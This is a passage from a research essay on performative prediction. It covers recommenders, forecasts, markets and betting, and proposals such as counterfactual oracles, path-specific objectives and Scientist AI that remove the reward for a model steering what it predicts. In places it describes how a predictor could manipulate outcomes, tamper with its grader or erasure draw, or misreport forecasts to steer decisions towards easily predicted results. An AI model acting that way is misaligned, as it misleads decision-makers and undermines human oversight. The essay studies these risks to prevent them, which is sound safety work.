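Performative power also limits how much a firm could gain by steering what it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that, under certain conditions, the gap between the loss of a model fitted to current data and the lowest achievable loss is at most a constant times the firm's performative power. They compare a firm with no performative power to a price taker in economics, which has to accept the market price. In a simple model of competition, each firm's power falls to zero when two firms offer perfect substitutes, while a firm's power grows if it can personalise its predictions.

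A large measured P therefore shows that a firm could steer users, but not that steering would benefit the firm or that any system does it. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for demoting rival shopping services and giving its own a prominent place. Google was using its power over clicks, but the alleged benefit was business for its own service, not a lower prediction error.

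### Whether recommenders change what people want

A recommender can influence a single click without changing anyone's tastes. Lasting changes in taste are harder to demonstrate, partly because the recommender and its users are learning at the same time.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a short-video platform that tried to get people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform ranked videos of celebrities encouraging sleep higher for a randomly chosen group of users. Those users' late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and their overall use rose by 2.18%. Their use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

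According to the researchers, the recommender had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it collected little data that could correct the estimate. The campaign produced that data, and the recommender then offered more celebrity videos. This is a rare case with evidence that a changed outcome became training data and altered later recommendations.

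It isn't evidence of steering, though. If the explanation is right, the recommender became better at predicting tastes that people already had, which lowers the divergence without changing the entropy. The platform's staff chose the campaign, and they wanted the opposite result. Random assignment shows only that the campaign as a whole increased use. Luo and colleagues use changes in the mix of recommended videos to argue that the algorithm's learning was responsible, but some of the increase could have persisted because users had formed a new habit. The platform could separate the two effects by repeating the campaign and preventing the recommender from learning from half of the people who saw it.

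Claims about recommenders making people predictable often confuse two kinds of system. A click predictor scores well when its forecasts match what people do, while an engagement maximiser is rewarded when people click, watch or stay. The table compares what each system gains from three users, assuming accurate forecasts.

| User's chance of clicking | Click predictor's expected Brier loss | Engagement maximiser's expected clicks |
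|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Both systems would do better if the middle user started clicking on almost everything, but only the click predictor would also do better if that user became bored and ignored almost everything. A platform full of enthusiastic users with narrow tastes is therefore weak evidence of steering towards predictability, because a system not optimised for predictability would produce it too. A recommender that drove people to consistently ignore what it showed them would be much stronger evidence.

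Many platforms combine a model that predicts clicks with a separate rule that chooses what to show. If the model learns only from recorded clicks and the rule picks the items with the highest forecasts, the combination can change its audience a great deal even though nothing rewards the model for doing so.

Training a recommender for long-term engagement rewards it more directly for changing users' tastes, since some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more videos cater to them. In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender trained this way pushed users' preferences towards a single point. One that considered only the immediate response did so less strongly. The long-term system did 35% worse than the short-term one on a measure that penalises departures from how preferences would have developed under random recommendations.

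*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) gives the usual reason for expecting short horizons to help: tastes change slowly, so a system that looks only a short way ahead cannot detect its effect on them. The simulation suggests that a short horizon removes the reward for shifting preferences but does not prevent every shift. Both works used simulated users. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice. The video experiment does not fill that gap, because it measured only what people watched and for how long.

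### Public forecasts of prices and elections

Financial markets provide one of the oldest examples of a model that changed what it described. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' title echoes *An Engine, Not a Camera*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's book about options, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. The Black–Scholes formula for pricing options appeared in 1973, the year an options exchange opened in Chicago. Prices there fitted the formula poorly at first. Traders began to carry sheets of prices calculated from it, and the fit improved greatly over the following years. The fit worsened again after the 1987 stock market crash, because options that would pay out in another crash stayed more expensive than the formula implied.

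MacKenzie argues that traders' use of the formula helped make it accurate. Other changes, such as those in the cost of trading, also brought the market closer to the formula's assumptions. Traders may also have relied on the formula more as it fitted better, which would be a loose kind of selection. But it also helped them manage risk, so its history does not show that anyone adopted it for its power to move prices.

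A famous investor's public predictions can affect results in ways that make her look right or wrong. If she buys a share at $30 and her followers push it to $33, her judgement looks correct for a while, whether or not the company earns enough to justify the price. Her warnings may instead make her look wrong. Suppose a group of funds backs ten new companies, whose returns are 6%, 7% and so on up to 15%, an average of 10.5%. She says that returns in this business are too low, and half the money leaves. If the funds keep only the best five companies, their average return rises to 13%, and she appears to have been wrong. An observer who judged her only by later returns would learn little about her skill. This argument depends on the funds being able to tell good companies from bad ones, and it would be hard to test because so many other things affect returns.

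The evidence is better for elections. In some French overseas territories, people used to vote after exit polls had revealed the result on the mainland. A change in the law ended this, and Rebecca Morton and colleagues used the change to estimate in 2015 that knowing the result reduced turnout by about 11 percentage points. An exit poll is far more conclusive than a forecast made weeks earlier, so ordinary forecasts probably have smaller effects. In a 2020 study of American forecasts, Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes found that expressing a lead as a probability of winning made people more certain of the result. In an experimental game, it also made them less willing to pay to vote.

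Lower turnout changes the winner only if one side's supporters stay at home more than the other's. Even if a forecast did change the winner, the forecaster would not usually have learned to make that happen, because forecasters see one result per election and cannot see what would have followed a different forecast.

### Bettors who interfere with the outcome

People who bet on an event have a simpler reason to influence it: they can make money, and they don't need a training process to discover this. In November 2025, US prosecutors charged two Major League Baseball pitchers with taking bribes to throw certain pitches as agreed in advance with gamblers, who allegedly won hundreds of thousands of dollars. The pitchers pleaded not guilty. The alleged scheme depended on bets on single pitches, which one player can control without losing the game.

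Some bets are even easier to control. In October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, ended a call with investors by reading out a list of words that people had been betting would or would not be said during the call. He said he had been watching the market, and later described reading the list as a spontaneous joke. Even if nobody profited, the episode shows that one person could settle such a bet in a few seconds at no cost.

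Bettors can also interfere with how the market measures an event instead of with the event itself. The Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, publishes a map of the fighting in Ukraine that the prediction market Polymarket has used to settle bets. In November 2025 the institute said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the map overnight. The change showed a Russian advance in the town of Myrnohrad at about the time a bet on the town was due to be settled. The timing suggests a betting motive but does not prove it. Such tampering would lower the bettor's measured error without making the real event more predictable.

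Successful bets alone are poor evidence of interference. After the US elections in November 2026, the *New York Times* raised questions about a Polymarket trader who had won money on Senate races. *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory* (Abrams, 2026) examined the trader's wider record and found other possible explanations for the bets. Even if the trader had inside information, using it would have been better prediction rather than interference. Showing interference requires evidence of what the bettor did to the event, which the betting record does not contain.

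These cases make it plausible that a capable agent would interfere if it had a stake in the outcome and the means to affect it. They are much weaker evidence that a predictor whose only output is a number would do so, because the gamblers understood how the bet would pay, could act separately from making it, and chose events that one person could control.

### Data that would reveal an incentive to steer

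A company's ordinary records are usually not enough to establish whether a predictor steers, because several processes can produce the same pattern in them. Suppose a recommender's error falls while its users' tastes become narrower. Steering would produce both trends, but the recommender may instead have learned more about its users, the users may have settled into habits of their own, or people with unusual tastes may have left for a rival. The recommender may also have changed its users' tastes as a side effect of optimising for engagement.

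Randomly varying the predictions removes much of this ambiguity. It lets researchers estimate the response function, which describes how people respond to each prediction, and then calculate whether any inaccurate prediction would score better than an accurate one. Large platforms are already able to run experiments of this kind. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* *(2025)* describes an experiment at Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, each group saw more of one category, such as unscripted shows, in place of randomly chosen titles from outside it. With groups that large, a change in click rate from 5% to 5.1% would be clearly distinguishable from chance.

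Such an experiment can establish that an incentive is present, but not whether training would lead a recommender to act on it. To test that, the platform would have to vary how it selects its recommenders. It could keep some versions because they accurately predict the people they have been serving, and others because they accurately predict people served by a different system. Only versions in the first group can improve their chances of being kept by changing their audience. If they changed it more than equally accurate versions in the second group did, and in ways that made clicks easier to predict, that would be good evidence that selection had led them to act on the incentive. Krueger and colleagues made a similar comparison with simulated users, but none of the studies of real platforms described here did so.

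Outsiders could not run this test because, although a browser extension can rearrange search results, it cannot show which clicks a company used for training or why the company replaced one model with another. Election forecasters face a different obstacle. They would need thousands of elections, more than they have, to detect a gain as small as the one in the ballot example.

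## Training setups that keep a forecast's effects out of the learning signal

Developers can try to prevent a model from steering outcomes without first proving that it does so. Training rewards steering only if the forecast changes the outcome, the outcome changes the score, and the score changes the model or determines which model developers keep. If developers break any of these links, training no longer rewards steering, even if people still read the forecasts and react to them.

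### Fixed data and immediate scores

The simplest method is to train only on events that are already over, as with the resolved forecasting questions described earlier. The system then can't improve its score by influencing what it predicts.

Developers can undo this protection if they choose between versions of the model based on how well each predicts in live use. In the even race described earlier, a forecast of 50% leaves a candidate's true chance at 50%, while a forecast of 100% raises it to 90%. Suppose training has produced two checkpoints (saved versions of the model), one that forecasts 50% and one that forecasts 100%. On past races that were even, the 100% checkpoint has an expected Brier loss of 0.50, compared with 0.25 for the other. But if the developers publish each checkpoint's forecast in one live race and keep the checkpoint with the lower loss, they will keep the 100% checkpoint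 nine times in ten.

Retraining on data that earlier forecasts influenced lets their effects into the learning signal, but this is a smaller problem because it tends towards an accurate forecast rather than the best-scoring one. The accurate forecast may still be self-fulfilling, as when forecasting a 90% chance of a bank run makes the run that likely.

Myopic training scores each output only on its immediate result, so a model gains nothing by accepting a worse score now to make later events easier to predict. Myopic training doesn't help in the ballot example, where the forecast influences the same event that determines its score. In Krueger and colleagues' tests, plain gradient training almost never taught models to steer later rounds, but adding selection between models often did.

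A training rule can also look myopic but still favour networks that influence later tasks. A commenter on Wei Dai's forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) describes a method that replaces a network with a random one whenever it fails its current task, and otherwise leaves it alone. Suppose the replacements are equally likely to be a network that makes later tasks easier and fails 1% of them, or one that doesn't and fails 5%. The first lasts for 100 tasks on average and the second for 20, so the network that makes later tasks easier will be in place about five-sixths of the time.

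Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, suggested in the same discussion asking whether training is more likely to produce a model with the unwanted habit. The answer is clearly yes for the replacement method. He thought it was usually no for standard algorithms, most of which converge at least roughly on the best results within each episode. Hubinger replied that a model might still learn to plan across episodes if that were the simplest habit to learn, especially where actions in one episode affect the next.

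### Counterfactual oracles

An oracle only answers questions, but its answers can change events. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) warns that the result could be a self-fulfilling prophecy even if the AI is unaware of its situation. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed the "counterfactual oracle", a way to train an oracle on live questions without rewarding it for such effects.

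1. The oracle answers a question about something measurable, such as a share price in three months. Nobody sees the answer yet.
2. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer.
3. Usually the answer survives. The oracle gets a reward of zero and its episode ends, and only then do people read the answer.
4. Occasionally the system erases the answer, so nobody ever reads it. An automated grader keeps a hidden copy, waits for the event and scores the copy with a proper scoring rule.

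The reward is therefore

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where F is the quantity in question, o is the answer, S is the scoring rule, and I_E is 1 if the system erases the answer and 0 otherwise. The answer can't affect F in the only cases that earn a score. The oracle does best by reporting E(F | E), the value it expects if nobody reads its answer.

Suppose the erasure rate is 1%, and the ballot measure would have a 50% chance of passing if nobody published a forecast. The oracle's expected loss per question is then

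0.01 × [(p − 0.5)² + 0.25].

The penalty is 0.0025 for a forecast of 50% and 0.0034 for a forecast of 80%. The 80% forecast loses the advantage it had when every forecast was public, because the oracle receives no score when voters see its forecast.

The first drawback is inaccuracy. When the oracle publishes its 50%, the true chance becomes 56%, so readers get a number six points too low. Readers may want this inaccuracy when the forecast is a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks hopes the answer will prove false once people act on it.

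The second drawback is that the setup yields little training data. Only about ten in 1,000 questions produce a score, and nobody gets an answer to those ten. A run of 100 questions has more than a one-in-three chance of producing no scores.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody saw the forecast, a company made its ordinary profit. If people did see it, the company made 70% of its ordinary profit plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero when nobody saw the forecast, but not when people did. If a company's ordinary profit is 20, the network learns to forecast 20, and the company makes 26 once that forecast is published. A network trained on profits after publication would instead learn to forecast 35, the only figure that remains correct when published. The experiment shows that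 the method teaches the intended answer, but it didn't test for tampering, because the network had no way to interfere with its training.

A machine must also be able to grade the answers. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tries the treatment when the system erases the answer. Users cannot ask a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which people read the second's answer.

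The same problem arises if several groups run oracles independently. Suppose ten groups forecast the stock market, and each has an independent 1% chance of erasing its oracle's answer. When one group erases its answer, the other nine answers are all public 91% of the time. Each oracle is then trained on a market reacting to forecasts much like its own, so together the oracles can settle on a self-fulfilling forecast. The groups could avoid this by sharing one random draw, so that all ten answers are erased together.

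Commenters in *problems with counterfactual oracles*, a forum discussion, argued that a learner that gets zero reward for almost every answer, good or bad, may learn the wrong lesson, so it would be better to skip the update than to give a zero. They also objected that the design needs a grader the oracle can't manipulate. This shifts the manipulation problem from people to a machine, and a sufficiently capable system might find it easier to tamper with the machine than to predict well.

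Wei Dai first wrote that tampering could not happen if the grader only measured the distance between the answer and the recorded outcome, but he later qualified this. A model that aims to predict the outcome behaves the same as one that aims to make the recorded loss small until they get a chance to tamper. The random draw also needs protection. If the reward is the negative of the Brier loss, the best possible reward is zero, so an oracle that could influence the draw would do best by preventing all erasures. These dangers are remote for a small network that outputs one number, but the design was meant for superintelligent systems.

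Christiano argues in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* for choosing training cases at random after the system has answered, because they then resemble the questions it gets in use. This lets training keep up with a changing world, unlike training on a fixed dataset. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* gives up this advantage so that people can read every answer. It erases answers only inside the model that the AI uses for planning, so no real unread cases test whether that model is right.

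Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, restricts the AI to a short list of permitted answers. This limits how persuasive an answer can be, but the AI is still rewarded for steering the outcome. Suppose the newspaper's AI may say only "yes" or "no" to whether there will be a bank run, and readers treat these as forecasts of 100% and 0%. Under the earlier response function, "yes" comes true 94.6% of the time and "no" 91.9%, so an AI rewarded for being right would say "yes" and cause the run.

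### Predictors that still model their own influence

Training on historical data neither rewards nor penalises a model for taking its own influence into account. The model might therefore still steer outcomes once its forecasts can affect them, a possibility Hudson raised. Hubinger and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that the text used to train language models includes examples of people reasoning about how others will react to their predictions. A model could learn this reasoning and apply it to its own forecasts.

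A model that maximises predictive accuracy might look for a self-fulfilling forecast. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a model that prefers whichever future is easiest to predict, because "live humans are harder to predict than dead ones". They think it is plausible that models would maximise accuracy in this way, and that it would be dangerous, but they don't assume that models generally will.

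One remedy is to ask the model what would happen if nobody read its answer. But people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model may infer that something strange has happened, such as a deceptive AI taking over. Hubinger and colleagues suggest committing in advance to ignore the answer if a random number generator gives a certain result, then asking the model to assume that result. This applies the counterfactual oracle idea to a model that has already been trained.

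Other predictors can let a forecast's effects back into the learning signal. If a second AI forecasts what the first would have said, and people read that forecast, the first model's answer can still affect events that nobody meant it to affect. Asking only about the past has a similar weakness. A model can't change what has already happened, but if it predicts as if similar models existed then and gave similar answers, it may give an answer that would have been self-fulfilling if they had all given it.

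Ideally the model would ignore its own influence, a property Hubinger and colleagues call consequence-blindness. This property is hard to specify because forecasts can have effects through readers, other AIs and the questions people ask next, and nobody knows how to make training produce it reliably. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that users will probably have to ask about worlds with no powerful AI in them. Such worlds become less like the model's training data as more of that data comes from a world full of AI.

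### Causal influence diagrams and path-specific objectives

All these proposals depend on knowing which causal links exist. A causal influence diagram shows these links as arrows and marks the system's decision and its score, called the utility. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses the theorem that a system can have an incentive to control something only if the diagram has a path of arrows from the decision, through that thing, to the utility.

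For the ballot forecast, arrows run from the forecast to the voters, from the voters to the result, and from the result to the score. Training on old elections removes the first arrow. Another arrow runs directly from the forecast to the score, because the score compares the forecast with the result. This arrow should stay, since without it training would not reward accuracy.

The definition behind the test compares two expected losses. The best-scoring forecast, 80%, has a loss of 0.232. If the forecast stayed at 80% but the voters behaved as they would after a forecast of 50%, the loss would be 0.304. Because the two losses differ, the forecaster has an incentive to control the voters. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves a related result, that an agent can intentionally cause only outcomes that lie on a path from its decision to its utility.

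The test depends on an accurate diagram. *Agent Incentives* (2021) shows that two diagrams can fit the same data but give different answers about whether an incentive exists, and that only the one with the full causal structure gives the right answer. A diagram of gradient training on old elections has no path through the voters. If the developers then choose checkpoints by their error on live forecasts, a complete diagram has such a path, but whoever draws the diagram has to think to include it.

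Farquhar and colleagues propose path-specific objectives for things they call "delicate", meaning easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for, such as people's political beliefs. A path-specific objective scores an action as though the delicate thing had developed as it would have under some default action, and counts the action's other effects as usual.

In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. Under a path-specific objective, the agent is scored as if its push had not moved the person, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person happens to fall in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, because the objective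 removes only the incentive to cause the fall.

If the default is to publish nothing, the path-specific objective would score every forecast of the ballot against a 50% chance, so the best forecast would be 50%, the same as under the counterfactual oracle. The oracle's training includes some answers that are left unread, which show what happens without a forecast, whereas the path-specific objective needs a model to estimate this.

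Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. They treated users' interests as delicate but allowed the recommenders to build loyalty through good service. When population-based training chose which recommenders to copy, it scored them as though users' interests had followed a default course. Across 100 runs, this reduced the drift in interests with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping reduced drift at first but increased it by the end.

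Some drift remained under every method, even when the recommendations were random, because the simulated users always became more interested in whatever they saw. Removing the incentive therefore makes a system safe only if its unintended effects are harmless. The method also requires a causal diagram of the real situation and some way of observing people's preferences. Experiments generally can't measure the quantities it needs for effects that take more than one step, so developers must rely on simulations or further assumptions.

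### The Scientist AI argument

Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others, is meant to cut these links. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a broad prior and a fixed dataset. The dataset records most text as something somebody said instead of as fact, which is meant to stop the predictor from adopting the goals people express. Separate code, called the scaffold, controls which predictions are released, using the predictor's own estimates of harm as a guardrail.

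Training must be consequence-invariant, meaning that the objective, the updates and the choice of checkpoint must not reward or penalise a predictor for what happens, or what anyone expects to happen, as a result of deploying its answers. This rules out choosing checkpoints by their error after deployment. The predictor may still learn to forecast the consequences of its answers, as long as training doesn't select it for causing them.

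Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version based on symmetry. If the possible futures can be rearranged without changing the past or the prior probabilities, training must treat a predictor and its rearranged counterpart alike. In their example, a point moves left or right along a line, and any forecast between 25% and 75% that it will move right is self-fulfilling. A predictor could use this to push the point towards position 10 from both sides. A predictor that satisfies the symmetry condition cannot do so, because any push to the right at position 5 requires an equal push to the left at position −5. It can still push the point towards zero from both sides, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge.

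That exception matters for steering because a reward for predictability can also be symmetric. In the even race, publishing 0% and publishing 100% both give a live Brier loss of 0.10. Swapping the candidates changes nothing, so training on live loss would pass the symmetry test and still reward exaggeration. The protection against steering therefore comes mainly from the ban on using live results. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relationship between the ban and the formal condition to future work.

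They handle a forecast's influence by treating publication as an intervention. The predictor must answer questions of the form "if we publish q, how likely is the event?", written

Q(y | x, do(Q̃ = q)),

where Q is the predictor, Q̃ is the published forecast, y is the event and x is the background information. The "do" means that somebody sets the forecast from outside. Merely learning that a forecaster had published 80% might suggest that the polls were good, whereas setting the forecast to 80% changes only what comes afterwards. For the ballot measure, a perfect predictor would answer 68% when q is 80%, and 60% when q is 60%. The scaffold then looks for a q that equals its own answer, which is a fixed point. No learning signal passes back through the published forecast.

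The safety theorem concerns predictors that are dangerous in a specific sense. Designers name a harmful event, such as the system escaping human control. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of that event by more than a chosen amount, compared with never answering. The theorem says that, at any point in training,

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

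Bengio and colleagues define R_shell and C_bad by grouping predictors into bands with similar training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If R_shell were one in a trillion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. If C_bad were a trillion, the bound would be 1, so it would not limit the chance.

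Within each band, the dangerous share can't exceed C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands can't either. This proof doesn't use consequence-invariance, so the theorem would also apply to a predictor trained by reinforcement learning, though probably with a much larger C_bad. The safety claim therefore depends on C_bad and R_shell both being small, which the paper argues but does not prove.

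The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a chatbot that could cause such harm only if its guardrail wrongly approved 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Without independence, the share could be vastly larger, because a single flaw could cause all the errors. If 1% of the predictors in a band had that flaw, R_shell would be at least 1%. Correlated errors are likely in neural networks, because they use the same parameters for many questions.

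The argument for a small C_bad is that nothing in the training signal favours dangerous predictors, so training could favour them only by accident. That is plausible if the ban on live results holds, but dangerous predictors could happen to share some feature that lowers the training loss. Neither C_bad nor R_shell can be calculated in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but failing to find them would not prove it.

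The argument also assumes that the exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail, which might be false if the data didn't reveal a hazard. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or interactions between predictors. The theorem also excludes milder steering. For example, a forecaster that overstated a ballot measure's chances by 12 points would not count as dangerous unless the designers had named that as a harm.

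### Where the choice goes

Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a capable system trained to reduce its prediction error might learn to influence the world. They reply that training never rewards it for doing so. They acknowledge that a prediction's effects can feed back in two ways, through later datasets and through the scaffold's choice of what to publish.

Later datasets may record what happened after earlier predictions. This doesn't reward the earlier predictor, whose training is over, and the new predictor can't change the records it learns from. But a reward can reappear if people compare the results of successive predictors. Suppose a company has two training recipes and each year keeps the one whose predictors had the lower live error. In the even race, a recipe that tended to produce extreme forecasts would usually win, even though no training run had used a live result.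 Bengio and colleagues say that deployment outcomes must not influence the selection of future predictors, but their formal requirement covers only the training process. Developers also can't forbid customers from switching to the forecaster with the best record, which would create the same pressure.

The records may also be too uniform to show what effects other forecasts would have. If the newspaper has only published a 90% chance of a bank run, its data contain little evidence of what would follow a forecast of 10%. The new predictor would have to work this out from other cases, or the newspaper would have to vary its forecasts.

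When several forecasts would each be accurate, the scaffold chooses between them using explicit rules that people can audit. In the bank-run example, it could publish 10% instead of 90% because a run is harmful. This choice still influences the outcome, but people have chosen the direction of that influence.

The choice is harder when no forecast would be accurate. In the earlier intensive care example, a forecast above 70% leads to extra care that cuts a patient's chance of death from 90% to 20%. Bengio and colleagues say that when no fixed point exists, the scaffold can publish the forecast closest to being one. Here that is 70%, which is 20 points below the resulting 90% risk, whereas any higher forecast would be more than 50 points above the resulting 20% risk. So the patients get no extra care, just as they would with a predictor that minimised its live loss.

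The guardrail compares publishing a forecast with publishing nothing. If patients without a forecast also go without extra care, 90% die either way, so the guardrail would not prevent this. A rule that minimised predicted deaths would publish 71%, even though the system predicts that the true chance of death would then be 20%. Bengio and colleagues list both closeness to a fixed point and predicted harm as acceptable criteria, so the designers would have to decide which takes priority.

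*AI Safety* (2026) would put the predictor inside a larger system that sends risky actions for further checks or human approval. That makes somebody responsible for such decisions, but they don't always have a neutral option. If an election forecast of either 30% or 70% would come true once published, whoever chooses between them may be choosing the winner. They could publish nothing, but then voters would have no forecast.

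## Scoring methods that remove the reward for steering

Customers will judge a forecaster by its record on real events, however its developers trained it, so it would help to score live forecasts in a way that gives no credit for steering. Most proposals start by changing what the forecaster has to predict. A conditional forecast gives the chance of the outcome for each action people might take in response, instead of one overall chance.

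### Forecasting the outcome of each response

In the earlier Covid-19 example, no single probability can be right, because any forecast above one half triggers social distancing that always works. But a forecaster could say that many cases are certain without distancing and impossible with it. Both statements would still be true after policy makers read them and imposed distancing. Boeken and colleagues point out that climate scientists already do this when they forecast temperatures under several scenarios for future pollution.

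This works because the forecast affects the number of cases only through the policy makers' decision. In symbols, the condition is

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A),

where Y is the outcome, A is the response and F is the forecast. Boeken and colleagues call such a target forecast-invariant. They prove that if all we know is which things influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when this condition holds.

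The condition fails if the forecast can also affect the outcome in another way. For example, the forecast might frighten people into staying at home before the government acts, and the forecaster would then have to condition on their behaviour as well. The response and the outcome must also have no hidden common cause. If policy makers impose distancing whenever hospitals report early signs of a wave, past records may show many cases after distancing even though distancing prevented some.

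Conditioning also simplifies retraining. Boeken and colleagues prove that one round of retraining on enough data gives a correct and stable conditional forecast, provided that every response had some chance of happening. Otherwise the data contain no information about the responses that nobody tried.

### How a forecaster can still choose the easier outcome

A conditional forecast can still influence which action people take. In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that this is enough to bring back the reward for steering. Hudson retells their example. Plan A succeeds 50% of the time and plan B succeeds 25% of the time. A decision-maker picks the plan with the higher forecast and gives the forecaster a logarithmic score, which is the log loss with its sign reversed, so higher is better. If the forecaster is honest, she picks plan A, and its expected score is

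0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.69.

If the forecaster says that plan A has only a 20% chance, she picks plan B, and the expected score is

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56.

The forecaster gains because plan B usually fails, so its outcome is easier to predict than a coin toss. The decision-maker's chance of success halves. She can't discover the lie by checking forecasts against outcomes, because nobody tries plan A and the forecast for plan B was accurate.

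In the intensive care example, extra care cuts a patient's risk of death from 90% to 20%. The expected Brier loss of an honest forecast is 0.09 without the care and 0.16 with it, so a forecaster does best by claiming that extra care would raise the risk above 90%, which leads the unit to withhold it.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule solves this problem for a single forecaster and a decision-maker who always picks the option that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so it can be designed without specifying which ones are good.

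In both examples, the forecast for the chosen action was at least accurate. Boeken and colleagues prove that classical scoring rules, which compare the forecast for the action taken with the outcome that followed, can't guarantee even this accuracy. The theorem applies to any classical rule under which an honest forecast of an unpredictable outcome can score worse than a slightly wrong forecast of a more predictable one, as it can under the Brier and logarithmic scores. For any such rule, some way of choosing actions rewards a false forecast about the action taken.

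Suppose a decision-maker picks plan B only if the forecast for plan A is at most 40% and the forecast for plan B is at least 40%. A forecaster who says 40% for both has an expected Brier loss of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for honest forecasts. Occasional random choices don't remove this advantage. If the decision-maker picks at random a third of the time, the expected loss is 0.22 for saying 40% for both and 0.24 for honest forecasts.

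That is an odd way to make decisions, and the theorem doesn't imply that real decision-makers use it. But it does mean a scoring method must either restrict how people choose or use more information than one forecast and one outcome. Researchers have proposed four such methods. The table shows the forecaster's expected score under each in the example with plans A and B, first if it is honest and then if it gives plan A a 20% chance. Scores are comparable only within a row.

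| Scoring method | Honest | Understates plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logarithmic score | −0.69 | −0.56 |
| Randomised decision with reweighted score | −1.26 | −1.48 |
| Share of the decision-maker's utility | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Divergence only | 0 | 0 |
| Own score minus an honest rival's | 0 | −0.22 |

### Randomising the decision

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a method in which the decision-maker gives every action some chance of being chosen, then divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the action she took. If she picks plan A with probability 90% and plan B with probability 10%, she multiplies the score by 1.11 after plan A and by 10 after plan B. The forecaster's expected score is then the sum of its expected scores for the two plans, whichever one she favours. The forecaster can't raise that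 score by changing her mind, and lying about either plan lowers it.

Someone who can score only one of many predictions is like an overworked teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and making the less likely ones worth more.

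The decision-maker must sometimes take actions that she believes are bad. Chen and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable when several experts forecast in a market, and almost always unavoidable with a single expert, because an expert has no reason to be careful about an action that nobody will ever test. The decision-maker can make a bad action very unlikely, but if its probability is one in 1,000, its score is multiplied by 1,000, which makes the results extremely noisy. Hudson notes that training a model this way could take an enormous amount of data. People may also doubt that she would take a disastrous action if the draw selected it.

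### Paying the forecaster according to the result

The decision-maker can avoid randomising by giving the forecaster a share in her success. A share that pays 1 if the chosen plan succeeds is worth 0.50 under plan A and 0.25 under plan B, so the forecaster does better if she picks plan A.

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, show that she can also learn how good the plan is by offering shares at a range of prices. The expert buys until the next share costs more than he thinks it is worth, which reveals his estimate. One such scheme pays

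my − m²/2,

where m is the expected utility the expert reports and y is the utility she actually gets. Under plan A, his best report is 0.5, which earns 0.125 on average. Under plan B, it is 0.25, which earns 0.031. He therefore recommends plan A and reports its value honestly.

A scoring method that always leads an expert to recommend the best option provably can't reward honesty about anything in the forecast except that option's average value. If a project might lose money, break even or make a fortune, the expert has a reason to report its average value correctly, but not the chance of a loss. Any extra reward for getting that chance right could lead the expert to recommend a project whose result is easier to predict.

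Boeken and colleagues found an exception. Suppose utility and score are both scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the decision-maker knows that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than Δ. She can then add an ordinary proper score, multiplied by Δ, to the expert's reward, because the expert can't gain enough from accuracy to make up for recommending a worse action. Plans A and B differ by 0.25, so she could safely add the Brier score multiplied by 0.2. If two actions are almost equally good, the added score must be tiny.

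These schemes require the decision-maker to measure how good the outcome is. She may not need a formula in advance if she can judge the outcome afterwards, but Hudson warns that it might change what she wants or her ability to report what she wants. The forecaster still has a reason to influence events, now towards whatever she will reward, which is an improvement only if she rewards the right things.

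### Scoring only the divergence

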